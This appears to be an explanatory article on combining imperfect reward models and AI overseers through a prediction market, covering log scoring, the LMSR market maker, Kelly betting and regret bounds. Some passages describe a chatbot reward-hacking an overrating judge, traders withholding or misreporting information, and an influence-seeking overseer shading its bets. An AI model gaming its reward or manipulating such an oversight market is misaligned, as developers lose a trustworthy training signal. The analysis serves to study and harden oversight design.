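# Combining imperfect reward models and overseers through a market: guarantees, manipulation and hostile members

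## Why combine several judges, and what would a market add?

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly through reinforcement learning. The system produces an answer, a judge rates it, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating is called the reward. People are too slow and expensive to rate every answer, so the judge is usually a reward model, a second AI model trained to score outputs roughly as people would. Reward models make mistakes, and so do overseers, the people or AI systems that judge outputs for training or checking.

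One response is to use several judges and combine their ratings, usually by averaging or voting. A less common proposal is a market in which the judges bet on what result a slower, more trusted check would give. The market price serves as the reward. Judges that predict well earn money, which gives them more influence over later prices.

### How a reward model learns

A reward model learns from comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers ask for a choice rather than a score because people score single answers inconsistently, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one chatbot answered "Jacob Zuma", while another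 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

From many such choices the reward model learns to give every answer a score. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a deficit of 1.4 gives about 0.2. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula.

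The developers then train the chatbot to score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting behaviour. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. Some developers also replace the human labels with much cheaper ones from an AI judge. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code directly, but Liu and colleagues point out that such checks capture only a narrow notion of quality and miss things like tone and safety.

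### Why the judges err

Human judgements are noisy. Two annotators typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), and the same person's ratings can vary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in different words. Averaging many ratings cancels only errors that have no consistent direction, and the less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Dropping them reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

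Reward models add biases of their own. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in preferring it to a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. An older model also favoured padded answers, while several newer ones, whose makers had tried to remove that preference, overcorrected and marked down correct answers for being long.

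Judges are also better at some tasks than others, so which one deserves more trust depends on the prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can pick the one right answer out of four. The best reward model overall, from Skywork, scored 98.4% at spotting answers that stray from the question and 77.6% on mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 80.5% and 89.8% on the same two tasks.

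Annotators who understand how a developer combines their labels may also gain by deliberately misreporting them, a problem that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats as basic to the design of training pipelines. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that under one existing method a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad. The labeller does this by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about, the labeller included, which distorts the combined reward. Methods that never reward misreporting remove this incentive, but with k labellers any such method can end up, in the worst case, with at most 1/k of the achievable benefit.

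Judges can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces experts' disagreements in safety tests of AI for mental health to the frameworks they worked from. A market could only predict which side the trusted checkers would take in such a dispute, not resolve it, so whoever appoints the checkers has already chosen the standard.

### Three reward models and one comparison

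Suppose a developer has three reward models, X, Y and Z, and two answers to the same prompt, A and B. X gives a probability of 0.9 that A is the better answer, Y gives 0.6 and Z gives 0.2. Each model is a component, meaning one of the reward models or overseers being combined. The training run needs a number before a panel of experts audits the comparison. An audit is a slower, more trusted judgement made after the components have given theirs.

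The average of the three is 0.567. Coste and colleagues name its weakness: if one component badly overrates an answer, the average still rises, and the chatbot can learn to exploit that component. The median is 0.6, and it would stay at 0.6 if X went to 0.99, which is why Kleine Buening and colleagues build their partial defence against strategic labellers on a median. The worst-case rule takes the lowest figure, here 0.2 for A. It holds up as long as one component does not overrate the answer, but it is so cautious that it can throw away good answers too. (Applied to B it gives 0.1, so the two figures no longer add up to one. That is tolerable in a reward and useless in a probability.)

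If two of three judges prefer A, a majority vote picks A and ignores how sure each judge was. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for agents that operate computers, proposes strict unanimity instead, because majority voting made approvals more reliable but rejections much less so. Developers can also use a weighted sum of the judges' scores, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents as the simple, common approach, but they still need a way to set the weights.

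Adding more judges does not automatically help. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI judges from seven model families how one sentence relates to another, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The judges tended to fail on the same items. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, nine votes with that correlation carry as much information as about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). On a second dataset, the judges' majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time.

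Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost through its shared errors, even when given the right answers. On that second dataset the panel lost 14 points, so reweighting recovered about 1.5 points at best, while following the best judge alone would have recovered 6.5. Matching the best judge is therefore harder than it sounds. A market is unlikely to extract a third independent vote from such a panel, but finding the best judge would still be useful, and Kohli needed the right answers to identify that judge.

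Some outside check is always needed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the judges' own scores can reveal an error they all share. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by one point. Their scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better and the judges had no such bias.

The ordinary rules don't use the results of such a check. If audits have supported Z's judgement nine hundred times out of a thousand, the average still gives Z a third of the weight. Developers do have remedies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends periodic audits where annotators' standards drift, and Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* mentions gold-standard questions, whose answers the organisers already know. Other methods learn whom to trust. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe one by Hao and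 Duan that shifts weight towards the most accurate labeller over time. A market also learns whom to trust, but it lets components set the size of their own bets, so that one with nothing to contribute on a prompt can stay out, and it reweights them through their gains and losses.

### Betting on the verdict

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on a future event. The basic contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise (Chen and Vaughan, 2010, *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*). A trader who puts the probability at p should buy at any price below p and sell at any price above it, so the market price can serve as the group's estimate of the probability.

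Here the event is that the audit panel prefers A. Say the contract trades at $0.60. By X's figure it is worth $0.90, so X buys and expects to gain 30 cents on each one. By Z's figure it is worth $0.20, so Z sells and expects to gain 40 cents. Y has no reason to trade. Then the panel reports and settlement follows, which means paying out the bets according to the verdict. If the panel prefers A, X makes 40 cents per contract and Z loses 40. If it prefers B, X loses the 60 cents it paid and Z keeps the 60 it received. Either way the better forecaster on this comparison has more to bet with on the next one. (A market maker, a program that always quotes a price, spares the traders from having to find each other.)

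Components can be scored by the money they win or by log loss, which makes the comparison between them exact. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a component gave to what happened, measured in nats. A component that gave the outcome a probability of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.105 nats, while one that gave it 0.1 has a log loss of 2.303 nats, about twenty-two times as much. If a component gives zero probability to something that then happens, its log loss is infinite.

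| Forecast | Probability that A is better | Log loss if the audit prefers A | Log loss if the audit prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| Z | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.223 |
| Plain average | 0.567 | 0.568 | 0.836 |

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Someone who believes an event has probability 0.6 and reports 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673 nats. Reporting 0.9 instead raises the expected loss to 0.984. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. One example is a penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

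A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport, but it may leave little incentive to put effort into an accurate report. Stanford describes an experiment in which students graded one another, and a grader who gave everybody 80% could earn an accuracy score of 96%.

Regret is the combined forecast's total loss minus the total loss of the best single component, which nobody can identify until the verdicts are in. Suppose X, Y and Z repeat the same three probabilities over 1,000 comparisons and the audit verdict is A every time. X then loses 105 nats and the plain average loses 568, so the regret is 463 nats, and it grows by 0.46 nats with each further comparison. If the verdict is A only two times in three, Y is the best component, and the average loses only about 0.01 nats more than Y per comparison. A plain average can therefore do very well or very badly, and its user learns which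 only after the verdicts are in.

Always following the component with the best record so far is unsafe. Chen and Vaughan construct a case in which two forecasters take turns being right, timed so that the current leader always fails next. Each forecaster is wrong about half the time, but anyone following the leader is wrong almost every time. Influence has to shift more gradually. The aim is "no regret", which in learning theory means that the regret per comparison shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate.

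In the proposed market, X, Y and Z are the traders, and they bet on the comparison of A with B. The audit panel's verdict settles the bets. The chatbot is trained on the market price, so its training doesn't have to wait for the verdict. Over many comparisons, will that price be nearly as good as the best of the three traders, even though nobody knows in advance which one is best?

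## How does a market maker turn bets into one judgement?

Without a market maker, X, Y and Z can bet only with one another. If all three put the probability at 0.9, none of them will sell a contract for less, so nobody trades and nobody earns anything for being right. The standard market maker is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson (2003) described in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*. A sponsor, here the developer, funds it. (If the traders are AI models, the dollars can be entries in the developer's ledger.)

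### Shares, prices and charges

The market maker sells a $1 contract, or share, on each possible outcome. Let q_i be the number of shares of outcome i that traders hold. The cost function is

C(q) = b ln(Σ e^(q_i/b)),

where b, the liquidity parameter, is a positive number that the sponsor chooses in advance. A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i is the derivative of C, meaning the cost per share of a very small purchase:

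p_i = e^(q_i/b) / Σ e^(q_j/b).

These prices are always positive and add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities. Buying shares in one outcome raises its price and lowers the others. (A well-known learning algorithm sets its weights by a formula of the same shape, a link that Chen and Vaughan develop.)

Before any shares are sold in the comparison of answers A and B, with b = 100, both prices are 0.5 and C is 100 ln 2 = 69.3. To raise the price of A to 0.8, a trader needs e^(q_A/100) = 4, which means buying 100 ln 4 = 138.6 shares of A. C rises to 100 ln 5 = 160.9, and the trader pays the difference, $91.6. That is about 66 cents a share, because the price rises from 50 to 80 cents during the purchase. If A wins the audit, the shares pay $138.6 and the trader gains $47.0, but if B wins, the trader loses the $91.6.

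### The same trade as a change of forecast

There is an equivalent description without any shares. The market displays a probability for each outcome, and anyone may replace the displayed forecast p with a new one, p′. If outcome i happens, the trader receives

b ln(p′_i / p_i),

which is a payment if positive and a debt if negative. For the trade above, this gives 100 ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 if A wins and 100 ln(0.2/0.5) = −91.6 if B wins, as before.

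We can show that the two descriptions agree by taking the logarithm of the price formula and rearranging it to get q_i = C(q) + b ln p_i. When outcome i happens, the trader's profit is the number of extra shares minus the charge, or (q′_i − q_i) − (C(q′) − C(q)). Substituting for q′_i and q_i cancels the C terms and leaves b ln(p′_i / p_i). The trader therefore earns b dollars for every nat it takes off the displayed forecast's log loss and pays b dollars for every nat it adds.

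The trader can't change the forecast it found, so it does best by choosing the p′ with the best expected logarithmic score. That score is proper, so the best choice is the trader's true belief. A trader who believes A has a probability of 0.8 expects to make $19.3 by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8, compared with $16.7 by stopping at 0.7 and $14.8 by going on to 0.9. This assumes that the trader cares only about expected profit, has enough money and trades once.

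### What the sponsor can lose

Suppose a series of traders moves the forecast from p⁰ to p¹, then to p², and so on up to a final forecast p^T. If outcome i happens, the first trader receives b ln p¹_i − b ln p⁰_i, the second receives b ln p²_i − b ln p¹_i, and so on. In the sum, every term except the first and last cancels, leaving

b ln(p^T_i / p⁰_i).

Each trader in effect pays off the one before, and the sponsor pays only the last. The final probability of the actual outcome can't exceed one. If N outcomes start at equal prices, each p⁰_i is 1/N, so the sponsor loses at most b ln N. For two outcomes and b = 100, that is $69.31, however many traders take part. The sponsor makes money if the final forecast gave the actual outcome a lower probability than the starting forecast did.

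A sponsor who already has an opinion can start the price there. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the sponsor's expected cost is then at most b times the entropy of the starting forecast, a measure of its uncertainty. Starting A at 0.9 lowers this limit from $69.3 to $32.5. But it raises the worst-case loss to $230, which occurs if the traders become sure of B and are right.

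The sponsor's maximum loss grows slowly with the number of outcomes. Ten answers can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, yet the sponsor of a market on the full ranking would lose at most 15.1b. However, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that calculating exact LMSR prices for rankings is #P-hard, even if traders may only bet that one item beats another. In practice, this makes exact prices infeasible for long lists, so a developer comparing many answers would have to run separate markets on pairs or accept approximate prices.

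### Choosing b

The liquidity parameter sets the sponsor's risk and the price's sensitivity at once. The figures below are for two outcomes starting at 0.5.

| b | Sponsor's greatest loss | Price of A after someone buys 10 shares | Highest price of A that $20 can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.9 | 0.731 | 0.932 |
| 100 | $69.3 | 0.525 | 0.591 |
| 1,000 | $693 | 0.502 | 0.510 |

The market is cheap to run when b is small, but even a trivial purchase then makes the price jump. Raising b steadies the price, but a trader with little money can then hardly move it, however good its information. Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Market Maker*, note that people in the field regard setting b as "something of a 'black art'". They add that an LMSR price keeps fluctuating if traders go on disagreeing, and fluctuates more widely when b is small.

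Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017) made the trade-off precise in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*. They distinguish two errors that depend on b from the error caused by the traders' own noisy information. The first is a bias that arises because the market maker keeps the price away from where it would settle if the traders dealt only with each other. In their model of cautious traders, this bias grows roughly in proportion to b when b is small. The second is the distance the price still has to move when trading stops, which shrinks faster with each trade if b is larger. The right value of b therefore depends on how many trades the developer can wait for.

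A sponsor can also choose b from its budget. Gnosis' *LMSR Primer*, a guide to prediction-market software, derives b from the sponsor's funding and the number of outcomes, so a sponsor prepared to lose $50 on a two-way comparison would set b at 50 / ln 2, or about 72. A LessWrong forum post, *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, argues that b should reflect how much the question matters. That fits the formula, since b is what the sponsor pays per nat of improvement. A developer could use a larger b for comparisons about dangerous requests than for those about style.

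Several researchers have tried to avoid using a fixed b. Brahma and colleagues tested a variant, due to Othman and others, in which b grows with trading volume, and found that it adapts slowly if the truth changes after heavy trading. Their own market maker learns from trades and usually loses less than the LMSR, but its losses have no guaranteed limit.

### The last trader sets the price

Let X, Y and Z trade once each, in that order, with b = 100 and plenty of money. Each moves the price to its own probability.

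| | Price of A | Gain if the audit prefers A | Gain if the audit prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 to 0.9 | +58.8 | −160.9 |
| Y | 0.9 to 0.6 | −40.5 | +138.6 |
| Z | 0.6 to 0.2 | −109.9 | +69.3 |
| Sponsor | | +91.6 | −47.0 |

The final price is 0.2, which is Z's forecast. If the three traded in reverse order, it would be 0.9, which is X's. The profits also depend on the order. If the audit prefers B, Z's forecast was the best, yet Y earns twice as much as Z because Y traded straight after X's bad forecast. Shuffling the order from one comparison to the next would even out this advantage, but each price would still be one component's forecast.

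Hanson argues that rational people learn from the price, so the last trader's belief already includes what the earlier trades revealed. If they start from the same assumptions and keep seeing each other's estimates, they should end up agreeing. An overseer that can reason about the price might behave this way, but a reward model that maps an answer to a fixed score will not.

Limited budgets reduce the problem. Hanson requires traders to deposit enough to cover their worst loss, so a trader who spends m dollars buying A can lower the probability of B to no less than e^(−m/b) times its previous value. The same limit applies to a trader who wants the price to be wrong. If X, Y and Z have $20 each, the final price is 0.49 in the original order and 0.60 in the reverse order, a much narrower gap than the one between 0.2 and 0.9 without budget limits. But neither price shows what the last trader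 believes.

With two outcomes, a trader short of money still moves the price straight towards its belief. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, proved that with three or more outcomes no scoring rule meeting mild conditions can guarantee this. Suppose three answers start at one third each, and a trader with $20 gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With b = 100, its most profitable trade leaves the prices at 0.454, 0.273 and 0.273. The second price started above the trader's belief and ended below it. A trader who believed 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 would leave the same prices, so nobody could tell from the trade which of the last two answers the trader thought more likely. Fortnow and Sami designed a modified rule that avoids this problem by having traders deposit their budgets first and scaling their bets to fit.

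### Traders who come back

A trader who can trade again later may do better by withholding information at first. Suppose Alice has checked the facts in answer A and Bob has checked its arithmetic. Each check independently has an even chance of passing, and the audit will prefer A only if both pass. The price starts at 0.25, b is 100, and Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again.

If Alice trades honestly at once, she moves the price to 0.5 when the facts pass and almost to zero when they don't, for an expected profit of $21.6. If she waits, Bob makes the same kind of trade based on his own check. Alice can then infer his result from the price, combine it with hers and bet on a verdict she knows for certain, which raises her expected profit to $34.7. She may do even better by first betting against her own information, so that Bob makes a poor forecast that she is later paid to correct.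 *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) analyses this strategy.

Whether a trader profits by waiting depends on how the traders' information is related. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, proved that honest, immediate trading is the only equilibrium when the traders' signals are independent given the true outcome. Their example is a batch of products made from either good or bad materials, where each customer sees only whether their own item breaks. These signals partly repeat one another, so the first to trade earns the most. Honest trading is no longer an equilibrium when the signals are unconditionally independent, as with Alice and Bob. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, showed that traders in that case delay as long as they can. Chen and Waggoner (2017) generalised both results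 in *Informational Substitutes*, showing that traders hurry when each piece of information is worth less once the others are known, and delay when it is worth more.

AI judges may not fit either simple case. Kohli's nine judges shared many of their errors, so their signals were not independent even given the right answer. Gao and colleagues found that honest trading can be an equilibrium for some information of this mixed kind, but they have no general rule for when it is.

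Traders who delay revealing information do not necessarily distort the final price. Chen and Waggoner prove that in equilibrium every trader is honest at its last opportunity, because it can no longer gain by hiding what it knows. Delay is a problem when a training run uses the price before trading has finished. A developer could discourage delay by letting each component trade only once, or by paying less for later trades, as Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues propose.

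### Matching all the bets at once

In a call market, all trades happen at once, so their order does not matter. The organiser collects all the bids, finds the single price at which purchases and sales balance, and carries out every trade at that price. Because the organiser only matches traders with one another, it pays no subsidy and has no b to choose.

Suppose X, Y and Z each have $100 and divide it between A and B in proportion to their probabilities. X puts $90 on A and $10 on B, Y puts $60 and $40, and Z puts $20 and $80. Of the $300, $170 is on A, so the market clears with A at 170/300 = 0.567. The $170 on A buys 300 shares, and the $130 on B also buys 300 at B's price of 0.433, so the $300 collected exactly covers the payout of $1 per winning share. The price of A equals the average of the three forecasts, regardless of who bets first.

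The drawback of a single round of matched bets is that nobody can build on anyone else's information. If Alice's and Bob's checks both pass, each alone puts the probability of A at 0.5, and the bets clear at 0.5. With a market maker, Alice would move the price to 0.5, and if Bob took that as an honest report, he would move it almost to 1, which is correct. Repeated rounds could recover some of the lost information, but they would also bring back the reasons to wait. Reward models with fixed outputs would not respond to the price anyway, so using a single clearing price for them loses little.

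It also makes a component's influence depend on how much money it has. If Z had $800 while X and Y still had $100 each, the same way of betting would produce a price of 0.31, close to Z's 0.2. The clearing price is an average weighted by money, so its accuracy over many comparisons depends on whether the money ends up with the components that forecast well.

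## Does the market do nearly as well as its best member?

Two easily confused theorems address whether a market's forecasts do nearly as well as those of its best member. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved one, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, for the proposed market, in which the components trade. Chen and Vaughan proved the other for a simulated market in which the components do not trade. In that market, each component has a share named after it, and the price of that share is the component's weight.

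### How Kelly bettors set the price

A Kelly bettor bets to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. A trader who maximised expected profit would stake everything on any favourable bet and eventually lose it all. Suppose a Kelly bettor gives A a probability of p, and the price of A is m. If p is above m, it stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on A. If p is below m, it stakes a fraction (m − p)/m on B. At a price of 0.567, X stakes $76.9 of its $100 on A, and ends up with $158.8 if A wins and $23.1 if B wins.

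X would end up with the same amounts by putting $90 on A and $10 on B, as in the call market described above. In general, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m if A wins and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if B wins.

To find the price, write w_i for the wealth share of component i, meaning its fraction of all the money in the market. Its stake amounts to buying

w_i (p_i − m) / (m(1 − m))

shares of A, where a negative number is a sale. The market clears when purchases and sales add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone, so the condition is Σ w_i (p_i − m) = 0. Since the wealth shares add up to one, this gives

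m = Σ w_i p_i.

If the audit prefers A, component i's new share is w_i p_i / m. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, if we treat w_i as the prior probability that component i is the one to believe. p_i is the probability that component i gave to the audit preferring A, and m is the overall probability of that result. The new share is then the updated probability that i is the one to believe. None of the three components has to apply Bayes' rule or change its own forecasts.

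The table shows what happens if X, Y and Z start with equal wealth and repeat the same forecasts, and the audit prefers A each time.

| | Share of X | Share of Y | Share of Z | Price of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.567 |
| After 1 verdict for A | 0.529 | 0.353 | 0.118 | 0.712 |
| After 2 | 0.669 | 0.298 | 0.033 | 0.788 |
| After 5 | 0.883 | 0.116 | 0.0005 | 0.865 |
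| After 10 | 0.983 | 0.017 | under 0.0001 | 0.895 |

### The bound and its proof

Let L be the total log loss of the price over a series of audited comparisons, and L_i the total log loss of component i. Each settlement multiplies i's wealth by the probability it gave to the verdict, divided by the probability the price gave to it. Multiplying these ratios together over the whole series gives i's final wealth:

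w_i e^(L − L_i).

The traders only pay one another, so the total is still one and no component can own more than that. Therefore w_i e^(L − L_i) ≤ 1, and taking logarithms gives

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

This holds for every component, including the best. If N components start with equal wealth, the regret is at most ln N nats, which is 1.1 for three components, 2.3 for ten and 6.9 for a thousand. The bound does not grow with the number of comparisons.

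In the earlier example with 1,000 verdicts for A, the market loses 106.5 nats, compared with 105.4 for X and 568 for the plain average. If A wins only two-thirds of the time, the market loses at most 1.1 nats more than Y, the best component, while the average loses about 11 more.

However, the bound limits only the total regret, all of which can come from one comparison. If one of ten equally rich components is nearly certain of A and the other nine are nearly certain of B, the price of A is about 0.1, even if the first component has good evidence. Wealth shifts toward the more accurate components only after the verdict, and by then the chatbot may already have trained on the bad price.

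The market also cannot do better than its best member. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) shows that the regret of this kind of Bayesian average is never negative. This is because the market's probability for the whole series of verdicts is a weighted average of its members' probabilities for that series, and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

A fixed blend of members sometimes beats every individual member. When A wins two times in three, a blend of two-thirds X and one-third Z gives A the correct probability, 0.667, every time. Over 1,000 comparisons, this blend loses about 9.5 nats less than Y, but the market converges on Y. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) gives an algorithm that competes with the best fixed blend, but its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. For ten components and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about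 960 nats.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds wherever the questions, forecasts and verdicts come from, even if an adversary chooses all of them. This matters in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot's answers change as it trains, so a component's past accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the next batch. The bound still holds in that case, but it is only relative to the best member, so if every component is wrong, the market is wrong too.

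The guarantee assumes that the bets are settled. L and L_i count only audited comparisons, which is a serious limit when audits are rare. The proof also assumes that wealth is updated after each comparison, so if verdicts take a long time to arrive, members trade with outdated wealth shares.

The guarantee also assumes Kelly betting. If the components are reward models, a developer can meet this assumption by having a program place the Kelly bets implied by each model's output probability. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest making Kelly betting an explicit option in prediction markets, because a market with other kinds of bettors has no general guarantee. For example, a Kelly bettor could win money from more accurate traders who bet badly, which would make the price less accurate.

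Kelly betting rewards accuracy as measured by log loss, which can conflict with other measures. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three outcomes whose true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market's prices are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and a forecaster's probabilities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster is slightly more accurate than the market by squared error, yet a Kelly bettor with the forecaster's beliefs would lose 28% of its money on average. The example is consistent with the theorem because the forecaster has the higher log loss, 2.73 nats against the market's 2.09, having given the most likely outcome only 4%. But a developer who cares about squared error should not assume that the richest component is the best one.

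The theorem also treats traders as price takers, who ignore their own effect on the price. With only three traders, that effect is large. If X knew what the other two would bet, it could maximise its expected log wealth by betting as if its probability were 0.83 instead of 0.9, which would lower the price from 0.567 to 0.545. The bound would still hold, but L_i would be the loss of the forecasts X bet on rather than the ones it believes. An overseer that seeks influence could choose to bet this way, but a reward model can't if a program places its bets.

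Finally, the market starts with a fixed membership, but a developer can add a component later by giving it some of the existing money. If a newcomer gets 10% and the other shares shrink in proportion, the same proof limits the regret against the newcomer to 2.3 nats from then on, and the bound for each older member rises by 0.1 nats. A component that gives zero probability to the actual verdict loses all its money and never regains any influence, so it is sensible to cap forecasts at, say, 0.99.

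### Betting less than the full amount

Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction λ of the full Kelly bet, because full Kelly betting makes their wealth swing widely. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this fractional Kelly betting is the same as full Kelly betting with the belief λp + (1 − λ)m, a blend of the trader's own forecast p and the market price m. The clearing price is then an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by each trader's wealth times λ, so λ acts as a measure of the trader's confidence in their own forecast.

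Suppose X sets λ to 0.2 while Y and Z bet in full. The price of A then falls from 0.567 to 0.445. If B wins, X keeps 84% of its money instead of 23%, and if A wins, X gains 20% instead of 59%.

This caution slows learning. The log loss of a blend of two forecasts is at most the same blend of their log losses. Substituting this into the bound gives L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)/λ for a component that always uses the same λ. With ten equally rich components, lowering λ from 1 to 0.2 raises the limit on the market's excess loss over that component from 2.3 nats to 11.5.

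Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated both kinds of bettor. They gave 100 traders equal wealth and random fixed beliefs about an event whose true probability was 0.5, then ran 150 rounds. With full Kelly betting, the price closely tracked the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened so far. The event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and at that point the richest traders were those whose belief was near two-thirds. The distribution of wealth matched the one Bayes' rule predicts.

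With λ = 0.2, the price kept fluctuating even after the observed frequency had settled near 0.5. The price behaved like an average in which each round counts 4% less than the one after it. This is a drawback when the true probability is stable, but could be useful when it changes. The simulation used one repeated event and traders who never learned, so it illustrates the mathematics but is not evidence about real judges.

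### A simulated market in the components

Chen and Vaughan's theorem applies to any measure of error that runs from 0 to 1, such as squared error or a count of wrong verdicts. After each audit, every component i has a loss ℓ_i on that scale. A program then sells εℓ_i shares of that component's security to a simulated market maker, where ε is a small positive number. Selling a security lowers its price, so the securities of components with large losses end up with low prices. These prices are the components' weights in the next comparison. The trades are only bookkeeping, so the components need no money or betting strategy.

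The proof compares what the market maker could owe with what it has taken in. After T rounds, the number of shares of security i is −ε times component i's total loss. If the market maker can never lose more than B, then

−ε × (best component's total loss) − (C(q_T) − C(0)) ≤ B,

where C is the cost function and C(q_T) − C(0) is all the money the market maker has collected. (It is negative here, because the program only sells.)

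The algorithm's own loss in each round is the average of the components' losses, weighted by the prices. If prices stood still during a trade, the market maker would therefore collect exactly −ε times the algorithm's loss. In fact they move a little. Chen and Vaughan call prices φ-stable if the sensitivities of every price to every quantity add up to at most φ, ignoring signs. The discrepancy is then at most ε²φ/2 per round. Putting this into the inequality and dividing by ε gives

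regret ≤ B/ε + εφT/2.

A small ε makes the first term large because the weights learn slowly, while a large ε makes the second term large because they overreact. The best choice is ε = √(2B/(φT)), which makes the two terms equal and gives

regret ≤ √(2BφT).

For the LMSR, B is b ln N and φ is at most 2/b, so b cancels and the regret is at most 2√(T ln N). The resulting algorithm is Hedge, also called weighted majority, which gives each component a weight proportional to e^(−η × total loss), where η = √(ln N / T). The developer has to know T in advance to set η. If T is unknown, restarting the algorithm for longer and longer periods gives a similar bound with an extra factor of log T.

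A market maker based on squared error gives a different algorithm, online gradient descent, which is a standard optimisation method with a regret bound of N√T. For ten components and 10,000 rounds, that bound is 1,000, compared with about 303 for Hedge. Chen and Vaughan show that all markets with convex cost functions correspond to methods that choose weights by minimising past loss plus a penalty. The penalty prevents the jumps to the current leader that made following the leader fail.

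### Why one bound is 2.3 and the other 303

For ten components, the Kelly market's regret is at most 2.3 nats in total, while the Hedge bound over 10,000 rounds is about 303. These are in different units. A nat measures log loss, which has no upper limit on a single comparison, while one unit in the Hedge bound is the largest error possible in one round. If the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and the algorithm picks a component at random according to the weights, it is expected to make at most about 303 more mistakes than the best component, or about three per hundred rounds.

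Converting the units does not close the gap. If no forecast goes below 0.01 or above 0.99, log loss is at most 4.6 nats, so the developer can divide it by 4.6 and run Hedge. The guarantee then comes to about 1,400 nats, still far above 2.3. The rest of the difference comes from the shape of the loss function. Chernov and Vovk (2009) explain this in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* using a property called mixability. A loss is η-mixable if, for any weighted group of forecasts, some single forecast has a loss of at most

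−(1/η) ln Σ w_i e^(−η × loss_i)

whichever outcome occurs. For log loss with η = 1, this expression is simply the log loss of the weighted average, so the average itself is the forecast needed.

With N components, a loss allows a regret of at most (ln N)/η over any number of rounds exactly when it is η-mixable. Squared error on yes-or-no outcomes is 2-mixable, so its limit is (ln N)/2, or about 1.15 for ten components. A plain count of wrong verdicts is not mixable, and its worst-case regret grows with √T, where T is the number of rounds.

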